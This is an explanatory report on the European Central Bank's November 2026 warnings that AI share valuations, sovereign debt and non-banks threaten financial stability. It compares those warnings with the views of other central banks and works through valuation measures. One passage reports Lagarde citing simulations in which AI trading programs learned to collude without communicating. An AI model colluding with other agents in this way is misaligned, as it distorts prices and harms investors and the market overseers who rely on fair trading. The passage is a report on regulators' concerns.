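# The ECB's November 2026 warning on AI stock valuations and financial stability

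## What did Vujčić say in Dublin, and what does the ECB mean by financial stability?

On 2 November 2026 Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke in Dublin at the Central Bank of Ireland's Financial System Conference. He listed three main current risks to financial stability: high valuations of shares in companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI), stress in bond markets, and possible losses at non-banks. A valuation is the price of an asset relative to what it earns or what investors expect it to earn. Non-banks are financial firms other than banks, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds.

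The ECB is the central bank of the European Union countries that use the euro. It published its analysis of these risks on 18 November in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a twice-yearly report on risks to the euro area financial system. Vujčić signed the foreword.

The Dublin conference brings together the financial industry and the officials who oversee it. The Central Bank of Ireland expected more than 300 delegates at the November 2025 conference, with a programme covering supervision, innovation in financial services and consumer protection (*Financial System Conference 2025*, 2025). The ECB's *Integrated, open and resilient* (2026), a speech dated 2 November and subtitled "Europe's strengths in a fragmenting world", is probably Vujčić's address. If so, he raised the three risks in a talk mainly about Europe's strengths.

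### A ranking, or a forecast?

Vujčić's later statements indicate his greatest concerns better than his original list of three risks. At Frankfurt Euro Finance Week on 16 November, he named only two. According to the Croatian news site tportal, in *Boris Vujčić upozorio iz Frankfurta* (2026), he said that the rapid adoption of AI and the vulnerability of government debt stand out very clearly as the main risks to euro area financial stability. The Swedish journalist Johan Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar*, reported that these two risks had grown most over the previous year. Colliander also wrote that the nature of the AI risk had changed, from expensive technology shares to a broader set of concerns that includes record borrowing, opaque financing arrangements, and competition with governments for investors' money.

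Two days after Frankfurt, the list again had three items, though not the same three. The ECB opens the overview of its Review with AI valuations, fiscal imbalances (governments whose spending and debts have outrun their revenue) and geoeconomic tensions, which cover trade disputes and disrupted energy supplies. AI and government debt appear on every list, but only the Dublin list gives non-banks their own item. The ECB is still concerned about them. In the foreword, Vujčić writes that exposures to AI and to sovereign debt (the debt of national governments) are rising, and that the vulnerabilities are "more pronounced in some segments of the non-bank financial sector".

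That sentence suggests how the risks on the Dublin list are related. AI shares and government bonds could lose value. Non-banks own some of these assets, sometimes with borrowed money, and their reaction to a loss could make it larger. The third risk therefore depends a good deal on the first two, so ranking it against them would make little sense.

Vujčić gives neither a date nor a probability for a fall in AI shares in the foreword. He describes a "potential correction", and the overview likewise describes markets as vulnerable if news about AI adoption disappoints. *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), by the news agency Xinhua, quotes a typical sentence: "A shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing". A repricing is a rapid change in market prices when investors revise their expectations.

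Statements of this kind describe a vulnerability and a possible trigger. The vulnerability is a weakness that exists today, such as share prices that leave little room for bad news, and the trigger is an event that may or may not happen. Central banks may be able to measure vulnerabilities but are unlikely to predict triggers, so they mostly write about vulnerabilities. The warning is therefore more modest than a headline about an AI crash would suggest. It is also harder to test, since a year of rising share prices would not prove it wrong.

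### The Vice-President and the Review

Vujčić was new to the job, having become Vice-President on 1 June 2026 after 14 years as governor of the Croatian National Bank, according to Frankfurt School's short biography *Boris Vujčić*. He oversaw Croatia's entry into the euro area in 2023 and holds a doctorate in economics.

The Vice-President sits on the ECB's Executive Board, which runs the bank from day to day, and on its Governing Council, where the board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks set interest rates. Vujčić also sits on the General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole. In practice, the Vice-President is the ECB's main public voice on financial stability. His predecessor, Luis de Guindos, in *Financial stability in the euro area*, likewise built his presentation of the Review around "three main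 sources of risk and vulnerability", and began with financial markets. In November 2025, before Vujčić took office, Insurance Journal (2025) quoted de Guindos as saying that a worse outlook for American technology and AI companies could lead to a market correction.

The ECB prepares the Review with the Financial Stability Committee of the European System of Central Banks, which links the ECB to the national central banks of all EU countries. The Review is meant to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public more aware of systemic risks. It is only a warning, and many of the powers to act on it belong to national authorities. Some charts in the overview include data up to 10 November, so the ECB was still finishing the report when Vujčić spoke in Dublin.

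The November 2026 edition has chapters on the economy and its borrowers, financial markets, banks and non-banks. Its coverage of AI extends beyond the stock market. Part of the first chapter covers companies' exposure to AI, and the chapter on markets includes studies of the debt that pays for AI and of large technology companies' growing presence in the market for euro bonds. Two of the three long special features are also about AI, one on its adoption in finance and the wider economy and the other on cybersecurity. The third examines large stock market flotations.

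### Financial stability and systemic risk

Financial stability is a state in which the financial system can absorb shocks and keep providing credit, payments and insurance. It differs from price stability, the ECB's main task, which concerns the cost of goods and services and so the purchasing power of the euro. It also does not require calm markets. Share prices can drop by a third in a stable financial system, provided that sound companies can still borrow, wages still reach people's accounts and insurers still pay claims.

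Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until it harms the whole economy. If a fund fails and only its investors lose money, the failure is not systemic, but it becomes systemic if the fund's lenders then run short of money and stop lending to others.

In the ECB foreword, Vujčić judges that banks are well placed to absorb shocks because they have ample liquidity buffers, sizeable capital headroom and robust profitability. Liquidity buffers are cash and assets that a bank can sell at once to meet withdrawals. Capital headroom is the amount by which a bank's own funds, the financing it need not repay, exceed what regulators require. When loans go bad, the losses reduce profits before they reduce those funds. The stability of the system depends on how large these three cushions are compared with the losses that might hit them.

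An expensive stock market is therefore not automatically a systemic risk. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra in June, Tobias Adrian (2026) first asked whether the rapid rise in AI firms' valuations should count as a source of systemic risk at all. Much of the answer depends on who holds the shares and how they paid for them.

Suppose a charitable foundation and a hedge fund each own €100 million of AI shares when the price falls by 10%. The foundation bought its shares with its own money. The fund put in €25 million and borrowed €75 million from a bank, on the condition that its holdings never exceed four times its own capital.

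The foundation now has €90 million and no debt, so it can wait. The fund has shares worth €90 million but still owes €75 million, so its capital has dropped to €15 million and the bank's condition allows it to hold only €60 million of shares. It has to sell €30 million of shares, a third of its holding, in a market that is already falling. Those sales push the price down further, and other borrowers may then hit their own limits. If the price falls by 30% in total before the fund sells anything, its shares are worth €70 million against a debt of €75 million, so the fund cannot repay in full and the bank loses €5 million.

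Both investors' shares fell by the same percentage, but only the fund's loss spread, first to other shareholders through its forced sales and then to a lender through its default. It spread because the fund used leverage, which means using borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset) to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy.

After its loss, the foundation may give less away, and households whose savings have shrunk may spend less, which slows the economy. A large enough slowdown leaves some borrowers unable to repay their banks, so even losses without leverage can reach the financial system. But this happens more slowly, which gives banks and authorities more time to respond.

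### What the three risks have in common

Valuations matter to the ECB because they determine how far prices could fall. Suppose a share costs €300 and investors expect a profit of €10 per share over the next year. Its forward price-earnings ratio is the price divided by that expected profit, or 30. If investors cut their forecast to €8 and still pay 30 times the profit, the share drops to €240. If they also become less confident about later growth and pay only 20 times the profit, it drops to €160, just over half its original price. In this example, the share falls because expectations change, even though the company has lost no money. Vujčić writes in the ECB foreword that current valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

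He adds that AI-related firms are taking on more debt, so disappointment could hurt lenders as well as shareholders. He also says that circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products, makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is. For example, a chip maker that invests in an AI company and then sells it chips will report the sales as revenue, though part of the money was originally its own. The Brussels Times, in *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), also reported the ECB's concern that debt-funded AI investment could spread losses beyond the stock market if sentiment turns.

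Vujčić partly credits optimism about AI for the euro area's resilience in 2026, because it has supported investment, market sentiment and global growth through disruptions to energy supplies. Xinhua cited euro area growth of 0.4% in the third quarter. But this support is also a reason for concern. If optimism about AI is offsetting some of the damage from the energy shock, losing that optimism would lower share prices and remove the offset at the same time, while the energy shock continued.

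Bonds are on the list for a related reason. Sovereign bonds are tradable debt issued by national governments, and investors treat many of them as the safe part of their holdings. In the foreword, Vujčić points to high government debt in many advanced economies, higher funding costs, and the growing presence in these markets of leveraged investors who react quickly to news. If sovereign bonds fall together with AI shares, an investor who counted on one to offset the other loses on both.

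Non-banks hold large amounts of both. Vujčić's phrase "some segments" reflects how much they differ, from a pension fund that owes money decades from now to a hedge fund that must satisfy its lenders tomorrow. He does not want the sector to be smaller. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) records that his main message in Frankfurt was that Europe needs more market-based finance, meaning money that companies raise from investors instead of banks, because young and risky businesses find too little of it. He made this conditional on new rules to keep the system stable as that kind of finance grows.

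The Dublin list does not include banks, and the foreword to the ECB Review helps explain why. In it, Vujčić accepts that banks' exposure to a fall in AI-related assets may not be material. He worries that they could lose money indirectly through their "strong links with non-banks", like the bank in the example above, which lost €5 million without owning any AI shares.

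## How did the ECB's warnings about AI develop, and do other central banks agree?

In November 2025 the ECB's concern about AI was mostly about share prices. Luis de Guindos, then Vice-President, warned of a correction, meaning a marked fall from a high price. A year later his successor gave a much broader warning, though hardly a more certain one. It also covered opaque debts and the risk that governments might have to compete with AI companies for investors' money.

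### How likely is a fall?

The strongest warning came from five ECB staff economists (Malin Andersson, Johannes Breckenfelder, Stefano Corradin, Kalin Nikolov and Maria Antonietta Viola) in a blog post on AI shares published on 17 August 2026. According to TechCentral.ie's *ECB warns that AI boom could lead to global stock market crash* (2026), they judged a correction likely because valuations resembled those at historical peaks. They compared AI with the railways of the 19th century, radio and electricity in the 1920s, and the dotcom boom. All of these technologies changed society, and in each case share prices soared and then crashed.

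The parallels illustrate that a technology can succeed even when its shares are overpriced. People who bought railway shares at the peak lost money even though railways succeeded.

The economists did not forecast a crash, despite the headline. In *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报”* (2026), the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported their caveats that nobody can predict the timing, that prices could still rise, and that valuations could end up much higher, even after a fall, if AI proves transformative. These caveats make the economists' judgement as hard to refute as Vujčić's later warnings.

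The economists' more useful argument was that a correction would be a financial stability problem for the euro area and not merely a private loss, partly because European households own about €440 billion of shares in the seven largest American technology companies. Many of these people never chose the shares but hold them through index funds, which copy a whole market and so put the most money into the companies that have grown largest. The economists also thought governments would have little room to contain the damage.

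A staff blog post represents the ECB's position less firmly than a statement by its president, Christine Lagarde, who was more cautious. On 14 September she said that AI valuations were very high and a correction was entirely possible, but that nobody could predict when it might come. She and her economists may disagree less than it appears, since 金融界 quotes them in words closer to "possible" than to "likely".

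Vujčić spoke on the ECB's podcast *Euro Matters* the next day. He said that investors had not seen such price-earnings ratios for a long time, if ever, and that these valuations might or might not prove justified. He was worried because exposures were huge and still growing. The episode came out a day after an index of American chip shares fell 5.86%.

### Four lists in nine weeks

In the same interview, Vujčić also named geopolitics and unsustainable government finances in some countries as dangers. The ECB's list of main risks changed several times between that interview and the publication of the *Financial Stability Review*.

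| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Main risks named |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Vujčić's podcast interview | AI valuations, geopolitics, government finances |
| 2 November | Vujčić's Dublin speech | AI valuations, stress in bond markets, possible losses at non-banks |
| 16 November | Vujčić's Frankfurt speech | AI, government debt |
| 18 November | *Financial Stability Review* | AI valuations, fiscal imbalances, geoeconomic tensions |

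The Review's headline risks are almost exactly those of the podcast. Vujčić left out geopolitics in Dublin and Frankfurt, and he listed non-banks separately only in Dublin. He had probably not changed his mind in between. Wars and trade disputes start outside the financial system and may set off trouble within it, while non-banks such as funds are one of the places where that trouble would spread. Which of these a speaker mentions depends on whether he wants to explain causes or how losses spread.

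The ECB judges in the Review that risks to financial stability "remain elevated", which Vujčić attributed to persistent geoeconomic uncertainty and growing exposure to AI, The Brussels Times reported. The ECB lists trouble with financing and competition from cheaper AI models among the developments that could disappoint investors. It also reports that government bond markets are still functioning in an orderly way but have become more exposed to sudden falls.

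In the overview, the ECB calls AI a general-purpose technology that may bring "potential systemic risks for financial stability", with losses that could spread across asset types and regions. De Guindos's remark a year earlier was about the outlook for a group of American companies.

### From shares to debt

Vujčić explained the change most fully in a Frankfurt speech, which the ECB published as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). Stretched share prices were no longer the main issue. In Colliander's summary, companies were raising more of their AI funding in debt markets, exposures were becoming more concentrated, businesses were adopting AI faster, and cyberattacks were multiplying.

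The move towards debt matters because lenders expect full repayment and may have promised the same money to someone else, whereas shareholders know that they may lose money. Morningstar quoted Vujčić's concern about "opaque off-balance-sheet financing structures", in which a company raises money through separate entities or long leases, so the obligation does not appear among its own debts. Outsiders then cannot easily tell how much the company owes, or to whom.

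He also linked AI to government debt, a connection that Colliander describes as new in the ECB's analysis. AI companies and governments sell bonds to many of the same investors. If the companies borrow enough, governments, many of which already owe a great deal, may have to offer higher interest to attract buyers. Vujčić left this open, saying that the boom's financing needs "raise questions about potential competition for capital between public and private borrowers". He was firmer that AI, government debt and non-banks could all cause trouble at once, with losses and shortages of cash spreading between markets.

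So by mid-November, the two risks he had named side by side in September had become linked. The ECB's *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026), a speech dated 2 December and probably also by Vujčić, is about responding with macroprudential policy, the rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole rather than single firms.

### Lagarde's other warning

The ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech dated 1 October and almost certainly by Lagarde, warns of risks that come from the use of AI and would exist even if AI shares were cheap. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported the same day, in *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, that she had opened a conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, which she chairs, with a speech on AI.

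She grouped them under financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics. In markets, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little human direction) could amplify shocks or distort prices. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), she cited simulations in which AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. This is still mostly a future risk, since only 5% of surveyed asset managers had let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously.

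The cyber threat is more immediate. Lagarde said the newest models could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack, which models from late 2025 had managed only in part. As an example of geopolitical risk, she cited an American export-control directive in June that led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access to them, abruptly cutting off European users. One model returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations the American administration had vetted.

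Lagarde had made a similar case in Venice in June, when she compared the international response AI requires with nuclear non-proliferation (The Next Web, 2026). On 20 November, two days after the Review came out, EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) reported that AI-amplified cyber threats were her biggest immediate concern for global finance. Her colleague Cornelia Holthausen also spoke of multiple risks from rapid technological advances in Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

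The President and the Vice-President therefore emphasise different dangers. Their views are compatible, because an attack could come at any time, whereas high valuations and debts build up over years. But Lagarde's ranking suggests that, in the short run, she worries more about another AI risk than about a fall in AI shares.

### The Federal Reserve agrees, and adds inflation

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) reached much the same conclusion in its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report*, published the same month, on 13 November. The Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed judged enthusiasm for AI to be partly responsible for high share valuations, and found that circular financing left some companies more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. The Fed also saw some protection in the strong cash flows of the hyperscalers, companies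 such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres. These cash flows reduced the companies' need to borrow, at least until this year.

In the report's survey about threats to the financial system, respondents mentioned AI more often than any other risk, but they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences. This is close to Lagarde's view. Frequent warnings about AI shares therefore do not by themselves establish that a fall in their prices would be the most damaging event.

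Five days later the Federal Reserve released *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), the record of a meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates. 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, repeats the minutes' wording on how many officials raised each point. Almost all discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint investors. Most noted that AI debt was growing fast, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements, and many considered the possible effects of a repricing. Only a few mentioned that exposures were concentrated in a handful of companies.

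These words show how many people raised a subject, not how likely they thought it was. An official who considered a crash improbable but worth discussing would still be among the "almost all". According to 东方财富网's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), the staff thought that existing weaknesses might amplify a shock somewhat more than usual. They saw high asset valuations and hedge fund leverage as the most prominent problems, and sound banks and household finances as important protection.

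Some policymakers were less sure about the banks, warning that weaknesses could emerge quickly even after a reassuring first assessment. Others suspected that the Fed's data did not fully capture some institutions' exposures. The ECB is more confident about its own banks, although it too expects them to suffer indirectly if non-banks get into trouble.

The two central banks differ most clearly on inflation. The ECB blames rising energy prices for higher inflation in the euro area and sees optimism about AI as partly offsetting the energy shock. Many Fed officials think the AI boom itself adds to inflation, because data centre construction strains supplies and pushes up the price of consumer technology. Almost all of them thought further interest rate increases might be appropriate. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) covers both concerns, inflation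 and opaque AI debt, in the same summary.

If the Fed raises rates to curb inflation that AI spending has helped to cause, it could trigger the fall in AI shares that its officials are worried about. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive and reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away. Several officials cautioned that ordinary interest rate policy is the wrong tool for dealing with swings in particular markets.

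### The IMF, the BIS and the Bank of England

Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was the least alarmed about valuations. In his June speech at Sintra, he said that the boom did not look, "at least so far, like a classic asset-price bubble". Profits had kept exceeding expectations, so share prices were not rising on hope alone. He would also expect prices to rise indiscriminately in a bubble, but investors had bid up some chipmakers while selling software companies whose business AI might disrupt.

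Adrian himself was more worried about debt. Large technology companies were financing about half of their AI infrastructure in credit markets, often for longer than the equipment would stay useful, so a company might still be repaying a bond for chips it had already replaced. The debt would be manageable while customers kept paying for AI services, but Adrian saw reasons to doubt that they would, including free open-source models and price competition among the leading developers.

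Adrian and Vujčić therefore agree that what matters is whether the profits last. But Adrian takes the strong profits so far as evidence against a bubble, while Vujčić stresses how much further they must grow to justify current prices. Adrian spoke in June, before technology shares fell that autumn and before the ECB published much of its work on AI debt.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, took a darker view at about the same time. In a report quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), it said the scale and pace of AI investment resembled those of earlier booms, "highlighting potential downside risks in the near term". The Reuters article cites British railways in the 1840s, the 1920s and the dotcom boom, much the same precedents as the ECB's economists used in August. "Near term" is vague,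 but it is a stronger phrase than the ECB's leaders have used.

Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden has focused on how finance uses AI. In her Sintra speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) discussed cyber risk, markets and payments, and urged central banks to adapt fast so that the next technological surprise does not become "a test of financial stability". Her position is closest to Lagarde's speech of 1 October, and does not show whether she shares the ECB's view of share prices. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, has put the cyber argument more starkly. The Next Web quotes her warning that AI in the class of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, "can be used to destroy the financial system".

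### An optimist at the Fed

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, sounded more hopeful at Sintra than most of his colleagues. He compared AI with the early internet, which he said nobody expected to create a million and a half jobs for Uber drivers. He also said that "we are in the first to second inning of this revolution", meaning that it has only just begun. If he is right, much of the economic benefit is still to come, and today's high expectations may be reasonable.

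But Warsh was talking about the technology, and he did not claim that AI shares were safe at current prices. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same comparison. He said the internet turned out better than anybody had imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble", in remarks Reuters reported from Sintra.

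## Are AI stocks overpriced?

Two standard measures of whether shares are overpriced gave almost opposite results in the second half of 2026. American shares were nearly as expensive as at the peak of the dotcom boom relative to their profits over the previous ten years, but cheaper than their average for the past decade relative to the profits analysts expected over the next twelve months. On the second measure, technology shares were slightly cheaper still. Both calculations are sound, and the results differ because profits have risen very quickly and analysts expect them to rise further. Whether AI stocks are overpriced therefore depends mainly on whether companies earn those expected profits and then sustain them.

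### Four measures and what they miss

The trailing price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the profit per share of the past twelve months. It uses profits that companies have already reported, but a single year's profits can be misleading. As Fortune (2021) explained, when profits spike to a level that cannot last, the ratio falls and shares look cheap. In a slump, shares look expensive just when profits are about to recover.

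The forward ratio uses expected profits instead, which makes more sense for companies that are growing fast. But it relies on forecasts, so it can be low either because a share is cheap or because analysts expect too much profit.

The economist Robert Shiller developed the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, to smooth out good and bad years. It divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), the August blog post in which ECB economists judged a correction likely, used CAPE to compare today's market with that of the dotcom era. But a ten-year average is slow to reflect lasting change. For the chip maker Nvidia, it gives each year before the AI boom as much weight as the past year. Fortune (2024) also noted that the American market's CAPE has been below its long-run average for only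 a few months since the early 1990s, after the 2008 crash. Anyone who waited for CAPE to fall to its average before buying would have missed most of three decades of gains.

Unlike these ratios, the equity risk premium takes account of what investors could earn elsewhere. It is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds, and analysts have to estimate it because nobody can observe expectations directly. Shiller's version starts with the inverse of CAPE, which is average profits as a percentage of the share price. At a CAPE of 38.7, that is 2.6%. Subtracting the yield on government bonds after inflation gives the premium, which GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) put at 1.49% on 15 April. Like CAPE, this method is slow to reflect changes in profits, since it assumes that future profits will resemble the ten-year average.

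### The American market in 2026 and in 2000

On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had a forward price-earnings ratio of 17.7. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026), the ratio averaged 19.8 over five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen. In late October 2025 the earnings analyst John Butters calculated a ratio of 23.1.

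The change was larger for technology companies. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at the American wealth manager Truist, put the sector's forward ratio at about 17 in early November, down from 32 in October 2025. The ratio was below the whole index's for the first time since 2017, according to 金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”* (2026). Reuters reached the same conclusion using another company's data, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). The sector includes Nvidia and Microsoft but leaves out several leading AI companies, because the index's compilers class Alphabet and Meta as communications companies and Amazon as a consumer company.

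The market looks expensive as measured by CAPE. According to a contributor to Findependence Hub's *Connectively experts on elevated CAPE ratio*, CAPE was roughly 42 in August, compared with a long-run median of 17, and had been higher in only 18 months in more than a century of data. The table compares these values with approximate ones for the dotcom peak.

| Measure | 2026 | Around the 2000 peak |
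|---|---|---|
| Forward ratio, S&P 500 | 17.7 (5 November) | about 25 |
| Forward ratio, technology sector | about 17 (early November) | about 50 |
| Trailing ratio, S&P 500 | 25.1 (15 April) | about 30 |
| CAPE, S&P 500 | about 42 (August) | about 44 |
| Shiller's risk premium | 1.49% (15 April) | below zero |

The CAPE figure is older than the forward ratios. By 20 November the S&P 500 was up only 1.0% for the year, according to the American strategist Ed Yardeni's *US SECTORS CALL* (2026). That was slightly below its mid-April level, when CAPE was 38.7. Ten-year average profits have also grown since April, so CAPE was probably somewhat below 39 by late November, which is still more than twice its median.

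The gap between the measures comes from expected profits. On 5 November the index stood at about 7,300, so a ratio of 17.7 implies expected profits of roughly $410 per index share over the following year. In December 2025, *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?* (Butters, 2025) reported a forecast of $309 for 2026. If profits fell to $309, the November price would be nearly 24 times profits, a higher ratio than in October 2025. The market is therefore cheap only if most of the increase in expected profits is real and lasting.

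### How growth and interest rates determine the ratio

A short formula shows why modest changes in expectations can move share prices so much. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of D next year, its dividends then grow at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so investors will pay D/(1 + r) for the first dividend, D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² for the second, and so on. Each amount equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is smaller than r, the amounts shrink and the endless series adds up to a finite price:

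price = D / (r − g)

The dividend is the share of profit that the company pays out, multiplied by its profit. Dividing both sides by next year's profit gives the forward ratio:

price-earnings ratio = payout share / (required return − growth rate)

With a payout of 50%, a required return of 8% and growth of 6%, the ratio of price to next year's expected profit is 0.50/0.02, or 25. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, the ratio drops to 0.50/0.03, or 16.7. If they instead raise their required return to 9%, the effect is the same. In either case the share loses a third of its value, although next year's expected profit has not changed. If both happen, the ratio drops to 12.5 and the share loses half its value.

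Expensive shares are more sensitive to changes in expected growth than cheap ones. A company that pays out half its earnings, with expected growth of 3% and a required return of 8%, has a price-earnings ratio of 10. If expected growth falls by one percentage point, the ratio falls to 8.3, a loss of only a sixth. The loss is smaller than for an expensive share because the gap between the required return and growth is wider.

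By this calculation, a modest change in investors' views could explain the technology sector's fall from 32 to 17. At a 50% payout, a ratio of 32 corresponds to a gap of 1.6 percentage points between required return and growth, and a ratio of 17 to a gap of 2.9 points. 樊 (2026), in *芯片股五周跌30%，科技板块估值腰斩，华尔街怎么看？*, reports that Morgan Stanley's strategists attributed the wider market's weakness mainly to the Fed leaning further towards higher interest rates and to forecasts of profit and revenue growth no longer accelerating. The first raises the required return and the second limits growth.

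The formula is only a rough guide to fast-growing companies because none of them can grow that fast for ever. With growth of 25% and a required return of 9%, the formula gives a negative price. Many such companies also pay small dividends or none because they reinvest their profits.

The value of AI stocks depends most on how long the boom lasts. For example, a company might earn €10 per share next year and pay no dividend while its profits grow by 25% a year for five years. If growth then settles at 5%, the company starts to pay out half its profit, and investors require a 9% annual return throughout, its shares are worth about €248 today, or 25 times next year's profit. If the fast growth lasts only three years, they are worth about €189, or 19 times next year's profit. The company would report the same results in both cases until the fourth year, so investors cannot tell from current results,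 however good, which price is right.

### Reasons to think prices are too high

The ECB mainly argues that valuations depend on very ambitious profit forecasts, but forecasts are not always too optimistic. At the start of 2024, analysts expected the S&P 500 companies to earn $244.46 per index share that year, and Butters reports that they earned about $243. At the start of 2026, analysts' forecasts for the year were far too low.

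But one year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence about the next, and analysts now start from unusually high profits. The data company FactSet found that the profit margin of S&P 500 companies, the share of revenue they keep as profit, was the highest in more than 15 years in the second quarter of 2026 and the second-highest in the third. If a margin slips from 15% to 12%, profits fall by a fifth even if revenue stays the same. A one-year ratio based on such high profits therefore makes shares look cheaper than they are. Even Yardeni (2026), a prominent optimist, wrote in September in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* that shares had become cheaper "assuming that analysts' exuberant earnings" forecasts held.

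Some of the profits are also weaker evidence of demand than they appear. In the second quarter, profits at the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) more than doubled from a year earlier, but FactSet noted that investment gains had boosted them. It attributed much of the growth in the whole index's profits to valuation gains at Alphabet and Amazon. A company that owns part of a private business can often record a rise in the stake's estimated value as profit without selling anything. Alphabet and Amazon both own stakes in the AI developer Anthropic, which probably account for much of the gain.

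When AI valuations rise, companies that own stakes in AI firms record gains, which add to the profits that investors cite to justify those valuations. If the stakes lost value, the gains would turn into losses at the same time as share prices fell. Analysts rarely forecast these gains, so the gains distort the trailing price-earnings ratio more than the forward one. Circular financing raises a similar doubt about revenue.

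The ECB's case also rests on market concentration. Its November 2025 Review found that large technology companies made up 31.1% of the S&P 500's value but earned only 20.8% of its profits, according to figures republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Investors were paying about 1.7 times as much for a dollar of these companies' profits as for a dollar of profits from the rest of the index. The higher price made sense only if the technology companies' profits would grow faster or prove safer.

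By the third quarter of 2026, FactSet reported slower profit growth for the Magnificent Seven than for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. One quarter does not establish a trend, but it weakens the case for paying extra for their shares. By then, though, the technology sector was no longer more expensive than the index relative to forecast profits. The index's concentration in a few companies means that a mistake about them would hurt nearly everyone who owns it, but it does not show that their shares are overpriced, since companies can dominate an index because they earn a great deal.

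Cheaper rival models could reduce profits even if AI becomes indispensable, a danger that the ECB and Adrian both raised. The effect depends on how much usage grows when prices fall. If a developer halves its price and usage triples, its revenue rises by half, and chipmakers and data centre owners get more work too. If usage grows by only 50%, revenue falls by a quarter. Cheap models therefore threaten companies that sell access to models more than they threaten AI shares in general, and businesses that only use AI would benefit.

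### How good is the dotcom comparison?

In its 2026 Review, the ECB drew parallels with the dotcom bubble and warned that a wave of large stock market flotations could be a sign of what Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) calls "late-cycle exuberance". Such waves often come near market peaks and can shift risk to inexperienced private investors, according to Kitson's summary of the Review, *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (2026). This is plausible, because founders and early backers know their companies well and gain most from selling when prices are high. But AI companies also need enormous sums for data centres, so they would sell shares even at a fair price. 樊 reports that HSBC expected Anthropic's flotation to lift technology shares.

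Andersson and colleagues base a deeper argument partly on a 2009 theory by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. In this theory, share prices can boom and then fall even if every investor is rational. At first nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. A shareholder can lose no more than the purchase price but might gain many times that amount, so uncertainty makes the shares more valuable. For example, a share with a one-in-ten chance of being worth €1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of being worth nothing is worth €100 on average. That is a fair price even though the buyer will probably lose all of it.

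While only a few companies depend on the technology, investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would damage nearly every investment at once, so investors demand a higher return, which lowers prices. In the formula above, suppose successful adoption raises growth from 6% to 6.5% but also raises the required return from 8% to 9%. The ratio falls from 25 to 20, so the share loses a fifth of its value even though profits are growing faster. Andersson and colleagues accept that strong enough profit growth could outweigh this effect, but they think it usually has not.

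In their second, simpler explanation, overconfident investors push prices above what profits can justify, and prices collapse when they lose confidence. Prices fall in both accounts, so the economists say their case does not depend on whether today's prices are rational. That makes the warning broader, but it also means their argument cannot show that AI shares are overpriced. It would apply to almost any transformative technology. They also draw on episodes that became famous because they ended in crashes, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

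The comparison was closer in 2025. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs* reported that the ECB then attributed high technology valuations partly to investors' fear of missing out but did not declare a bubble. The technology sector's forward price-to-earnings ratio has almost halved since its October 2025 peak. Truist measured a drop of about 42% over the year to mid-November, and *Wie nach Dotcom-Blase und Finanzkrise* (2026) likened it to the drops after the dotcom bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. But many technology companies' profits collapsed along with their share prices after the dotcom bubble, whereas forecast profits rose this time.

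### Reasons to think profits justify the prices

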